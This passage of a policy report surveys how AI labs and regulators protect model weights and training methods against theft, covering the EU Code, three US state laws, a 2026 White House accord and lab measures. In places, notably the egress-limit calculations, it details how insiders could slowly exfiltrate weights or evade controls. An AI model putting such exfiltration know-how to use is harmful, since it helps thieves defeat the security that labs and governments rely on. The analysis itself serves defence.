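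A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories to that chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commit to protecting their models and physical infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Each signatory writes a "Security Goal" that lists the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The Code does not set a minimum level on RAND's scale, but it mentions RAND's report on weights as one benchmark a company may use.

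ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the chapter as covering cyber security, physical security and insider risk. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the main kinds of protection as reducing exploitable flaws, preventing unauthorised network access, protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders. Even the insider measures are mostly about weights. A signatory is expected to run background checks on people who could access unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them. This requirement doesn't cover an engineer who knows a valuable training recipe but can't access the weights.

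Any model less capable than one whose weights the public can download is also exempt. As open models such as Kimi K3 improve, more of a lab's older models will qualify. The exemption makes sense for weights, because a thief could download something better. But the lab may still be using the older model's training methods in its next model.

The Code also requires labs to send written descriptions of some of their methods to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must report how it trained the model and how that training differed from its other models' training. It must also report developments that could change the wider risks from AI. The Code's examples include new architectures that make computing much more efficient and techniques that make it easier to spread a training run over several sites. The signatory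 may redact this report only if national security law requires it.

These are summaries, and officials have a legal duty to keep trade secrets confidential. But a summary can still contain the valuable part of a method, and a copy is now outside the lab's control. The summaries do help the regulator, which can hardly judge a new model's risks without knowing what is new about it.

### Three American states

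California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company secures unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Each violation of the law can cost a company up to $1 million.

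The law doesn't cover methods, and the weights clause has limits too:

- A company decides for itself how strong its security should be. One that promises little can comply more easily than one that promises a lot.
- A company has to report the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. It could therefore lose a model to a foreign state and have nothing to report until somebody got hurt.
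- The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A lab with efficient enough methods could train a very capable model with fewer, and the clause wouldn't protect its weights.

A company can redact its published framework to protect trade secrets or its own security. This is reasonable, since a full list of defences would help an attacker, but it leaves the public with only a general description.

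New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The act's security provisions also cover models rather than the know-how behind them. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework that combines the requirements of SB 53 and the EU Code, so a lab may be able to satisfy several governments with much the same document.

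Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An audit might show whether a company protects its weights as it promised, but the auditor may have no reason to check how it protects its methods if the company promised nothing about them.

A lab in a close race may reject a security control that it would accept if every rival had to adopt it. A law could solve this by setting the same minimum for everyone. None of these three laws sets one, since each company largely writes its own standard. A lab that chooses strict security therefore still risks falling behind.

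### The accord of September 2026

President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The two-page text describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

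1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

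The White House published the main deadlines on December 3, in commitments that the companies had made after meeting its AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The commitments set no deadline for an auditor to finish any work.

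The accord's first layer, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), concerns cybersecurity in the sense of preventing harm by the models. Companies are to monitor their models' abilities in areas such as hacking and chemical threats, and to make sure that the models don't break into other people's systems. None of the four layers, as quoted, mentions the theft of weights or methods, so these auditors could approve every control in the accord without checking whether spies can get into the labs or who can read the training team's documents.

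Another federal scheme may do more to protect weights. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes an unpublished framework under which the government would reportedly review submitted models for 30 days. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the company would limit its own employees' access. Even if the final rules match these reports, they would protect a finished model for a month, and its engineers would already have known the methods for much longer.

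Lawmakers concentrate on weights for practical reasons. A regulator can ask a lab how many copies of a file exist and who can open each one. To regulate methods in the same way, it would need a list of the lab's secrets, which would itself be an attractive target for theft. A strict rule might also restrict what researchers may say and where they may work next, and California law already protects their freedom to change jobs.

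### OpenAI

OpenAI has reported, or let others report, more changes than any other lab. The Financial Times described the first set in July 2025. OpenAI had introduced what it called information tenting, which restricts knowledge of a project to people on a list. While OpenAI was developing its reasoning model o1, project members had to check that a colleague was also in the "tent" before discussing the model in shared office space. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI kept some technology on isolated computers, used fingerprint scanners at certain doors, and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them.

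Tenting is one of the few reported measures aimed directly at protecting methods. It reduces the number of people who can leak and makes employees think before they speak. But it only works if employees follow the rule even when doing so feels rude, and an engineer may find it awkward to turn away a friend from another team.

The public accounts of how widely OpenAI restricts information are hard to reconcile, since some describe tenting while Reuters's sources described a monorepo. Perhaps the tents covered only a few very sensitive projects, which would be consistent with OpenAI's statement that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories.

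By November 2026 the offices had changed. Constantin, summarising a later Financial Times article, describes "tented spaces", turnstiles, and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms, each with its own access rules. A turnstile makes it harder to slip in behind someone else, but it doesn't stop one person from using another's badge, as someone did with Linwei Ding's at Google. A fingerprint scanner could prevent that. Separate meeting areas should keep visitors, and perhaps many employees, away from rooms where executives discuss research.

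The bugged conference room shows a difficulty with this arrangement. Leaders need to hear about several secret projects to choose between them, so their meetings bring together information that the tents keep apart. Someone who isn't on any project's list could capture the results of many projects by leaving a recorder in such a room.

OpenAI has also hired people who know how spies work. In August 2025 it appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. According to Constantin, it has hired from the CIA, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Former intelligence officers may recognise an attempt to recruit an engineer when a network specialist would miss it. Their backgrounds don't show how much authority they have to slow a project down, which would be more useful to know.

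#### The security sprints

The largest reported change is in the number of engineers who worked on security. One of Reuters's sources said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to AsiaOne. OpenAI later said that 25 per cent of its product engineers had taken part in its previous security sprint, a short period in which staff look for and fix weaknesses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). "Production" and "product" engineers could be different groups, but the two accounts probably describe the same effort.

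OpenAI gave up speed to run this sprint. If it lasted a month, a quarter of those engineers spent a twelfth of the year on it, or about 2 per cent of the whole group's work for the year. OpenAI has not published what they found or how much they fixed. A month's work can remove many old permissions and software flaws, but the permissions will build up again unless somebody keeps removing them.

On November 2, OpenAI announced that it was preparing another sprint with Cathedral, a security firm whose researchers will work alongside OpenAI's own teams and use its models to attack its systems. It did not give a start date. Four days later, it announced that Hacktron would test the connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Hacktron had taken over an OpenAI employee's account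 in July.

OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 for that discovery. It now offers up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Most reports will earn far less, and the July flaw might not have qualified for the maximum. Still, a maximum reward 26 times what Hacktron received gives skilled outsiders a much better reason to look for flaws and report them to OpenAI first.

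These measures all block leaks through software. An engineer who takes a photograph or describes an experiment to a friend has not exploited a bug, so neither Cathedral nor a bounty hunter is likely to detect the leak.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most detail about protecting weights. In May 2025 it activated a set of measures called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), mainly to stop skilled non-state attackers.

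**Two-person authorisation** means that nobody can get access to the weights without a second person's approval. If 50 people have access and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being willing to steal the weights, the chance that at least one is willing is 39 per cent. The chance that at least two are willing is only 9 per cent, and those two would still have to find each other. The benefit is smaller if colleagues approve each other's requests without reading them.

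**Binary allowlisting** means a computer runs only programs on an approved list. This blocks most malicious software, along with copying tools an insider might install. But an insider can still misuse an approved program, as Ding did with Apple Notes, which comes with every Mac.

**Egress limits** cap the data leaving the servers that hold the weights, so that a theft shows up as unusual traffic. They work less well when there is more ordinary traffic to hide the theft in. A lab that sends its customers a trillion tokens a day, at four bytes each, sends out 4 terabytes. A thief who could add 1 per cent to that without raising an alarm would copy a one-terabyte model in 25 days. If the limit were strict enough to reveal an increase of 0.1 per cent, the theft would take more than 250 days. But if the lab had ten times as many customers, the thief could hide ten times as much data under the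 same percentage limit. A growing lab therefore has to tighten its percentage limits to keep the same protection, or monitor each group of servers separately.

Anthropic described its egress limits as preliminary in 2025. By February 2026 it was reporting egress controls and allowlisting in a risk report, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Allowlisting is one of the measures RAND recommends at level 4, but Anthropic enforced its egress limits through the network, whereas level 4 calls for hardware limits. An intruder who takes over the network equipment might be able to raise a software limit, while a limit set by a slow cable stays in place until someone physically replaces the cable.

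Shortly before activating these measures, Anthropic revised its policy so that the ASL-3 standard no longer required protection against insiders who already had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, who had written about upload limits, criticised the change at the time. Two-person authorisation still makes theft harder for these insiders, but Anthropic was no longer promising that its defences as a whole would stop them.

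The egress limit also does nothing about access that a company grants on purpose. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to an outside contractor, on the day Anthropic released the model to a limited set of users. This access let the group use the model but did not give them its weights. An egress control would not have distinguished the model's answers to the group from its answers to any other customer.

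#### People and methods at Anthropic

Anthropic has said much less about methods. In a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei said the company limited how many people knew about each of its "compute multipliers", the discoveries that make training more efficient. Very few people could therefore leak them all, though more could leak one. This compartmentalisation is meant to protect secrets that an egress limit can't. But Amodei was speaking three years ago, and the company is much larger now. He also didn't say how many people knew about each multiplier or whether computers enforced the limits.

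Constantin reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Some of its "internal risk" employees, who look for threats among their colleagues, came from US intelligence agencies. In 2025 Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

Vetting guards against applicants who invent an identity to get hired. An interviewer can check that the person on the screen matches the passport, and an investigator can call former employers. Anthropic says in its securities filing that such applicants have targeted it. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in these filings, so a warning alone would mean little, but Anthropic is reporting something that has already happened. It does not say in the filing whether it hired any of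 these applicants.

Vetting works less well against people who become a risk later. An honest recruit may run into debt or receive a tempting offer from abroad, or a foreign government may threaten a relative. Anthropic's monitoring might detect it if that person began opening unusual files, but someone who already knew the secret might not need to open any.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and recommends a level of security for the weights of models that cross each one. It refers to RAND's security levels and recommends stronger protection for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Google DeepMind presents these levels as recommendations for the whole field, arguing that one careful lab achieves little if others leave similar models exposed. The framework does not give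 the level that Google itself has reached.

Google DeepMind's clearest step to protect its methods has been to publish less. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, after speaking to seven current and former researchers, that the company had tightened its review of papers and could hold back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

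A six-month delay is useful because methods improve so fast. By the earlier formula, six months of progress across all methods is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.7 to 2.4, although a single paper would contain only a small part of that progress. The delay protects only the paper, so a colleague can still explain the result to a friend at NeurIPS. A researcher who needs publications to build a career may also move to a lab with looser rules and take the result along.

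Meta's best-known measure is the closed building for its Superintelligence Lab in Menlo Park. Most of the company's employees can't enter, so many fewer people might read a whiteboard or overhear a conversation, and an unfamiliar face is easier to notice. The Financial Times's account came from a person familiar with Meta's plans. Constantin doesn't mention any divisions inside the building.

Meta's written framework is also about models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists the EU Code's security commitment alongside company policies, including Meta's framework of July 2025 and xAI's of August 20, 2025. Meta says it will restrict access to a dangerous model and protect it from theft, but for the most dangerous models it promises only what is technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI claimed its security was enough to protect its critical model information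 from motivated non-state attackers. xAI later said in court that it had discovered, nine days before the date on that document, that a departing engineer had copied confidential files.

### Who has checked?

Most of what the public knows about these measures comes from the companies or from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, but outside auditors examine parts of the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 reports, for which an auditor tests over several months whether a company's controls work as described. They also hold certificates under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Business customers often ask for such reports and certificates before they trust a supplier with their data.

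These audits are useful evidence that a lab has the basics in place. But the company chooses which systems to include, and the auditor usually starts from customers' needs. A favorable report on ChatGPT or Claude doesn't show how many people can read the latest training recipe. No lab has published an independent audit that measures its protection of weights or methods against RAND's levels.

Hacktron's researchers provided a different kind of evidence by breaking into OpenAI. They tested only one route into one company, and OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. METR has had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, but its published assessment covered how fast the company's models were improving, not how easily a spy could learn the methods behind the improvement.

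Outside estimates of the labs' security levels are rough:

- In May 2025, Thiergart thought most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. She thought that a few might have begun on level 4 and that some were much lower. She stressed that no lab had stated its level publicly and that this was her own estimate, based on her contact with them. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, where an egress limit around a data centre would not protect them.
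- In 2026, some time after April, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the labs at roughly level 3. It noted that some of their measures belong to level 4.

The two estimates suggest progress of about half a level in a year, but different people made them without a common test, so the difference could easily be a matter of opinion. The estimates fit fairly well with Anthropic's claim that it designed ASL-3 to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. That is close to what RAND expects of level 3, apart from the insiders Anthropic left out. OpenAI's statement that it invests heavily in defence against states is harder to compare, because a company can invest heavily and still be unable to stop them.

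These levels all refer to RAND's original scale, which mainly covers weights. Nobody has published an estimate of any lab's insight security level. Thiergart said that methods are much harder to secure than weights because they can be just a few lines of code. It would be surprising if labs had nonetheless protected their methods as well as their weights, given that almost nobody has asked them to.

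### Talk outside the office

Every measure so far applies to a lab's computers, buildings, documents or recruits, but researchers spend many of their waking hours away from work. A lab can warn them about spies, as OpenAI does, make them sign confidentiality agreements, and dismiss anyone it catches leaking. It has no practical way to monitor what they say at dinner with friends, and most people would think it outrageous if it tried.

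A lab can still reduce the damage indirectly. If tenting cuts the number of people who know a method from 200 to 20, the earlier example suggests that the yearly chance of a leak falls from 87 to 18 per cent, even if each person talks as much as before. That may be the strongest argument for tenting, but no lab has disclosed how many people are inside each tent.

Governments also have a reason to be careful about restricting what researchers say, because a rule strict enough to stop all careless talk might also silence someone with a good reason to speak. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, and the EU Code asks companies not to retaliate against people who do so.

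The table lists the demands beside the measures labs have reported. An entry for one lab doesn't mean the others do the same.

| Way out | What governments ask | What labs report | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Protection under the EU Code and SB 53 | Anthropic: two-person authorisation, approved programs, egress limits. OpenAI: internet connections blocked by default | Slow theft, copies on laptops, attacks by capable states |
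| Flaws in software | Protection of models under the EU Code | OpenAI: security sprints, outside testers, larger bounties | Flaws that a finder keeps or sells |
| Reading code and documents about methods | A mention of algorithms in a recital of the AI Act | OpenAI: tents and separate repositories. Anthropic: few people know all the efficiency gains | Anyone on the project's list; the size of the lists |
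| Watching or recording in the office | Physical security for models under the EU Code | OpenAI: turnstiles and separate meeting areas. Meta: a closed building | Employees who belong there; meetings that combine projects |
| Planted or pressured staff | Background checks under the EU Code for people who could reach weights | Anthropic: vetting and monitoring. OpenAI: former FBI and CIA staff | People who change after they are hired |
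| Papers and talks | Nothing | Google DeepMind: stricter review and six-month delays | Hints, and conversations about unpublished work |
| Job changes | Nothing; California protects them | Google DeepMind: non-compete clauses in Britain | Whatever a person remembers |
| Talk outside the office | Nothing | OpenAI: warnings about spies | Almost all of it |
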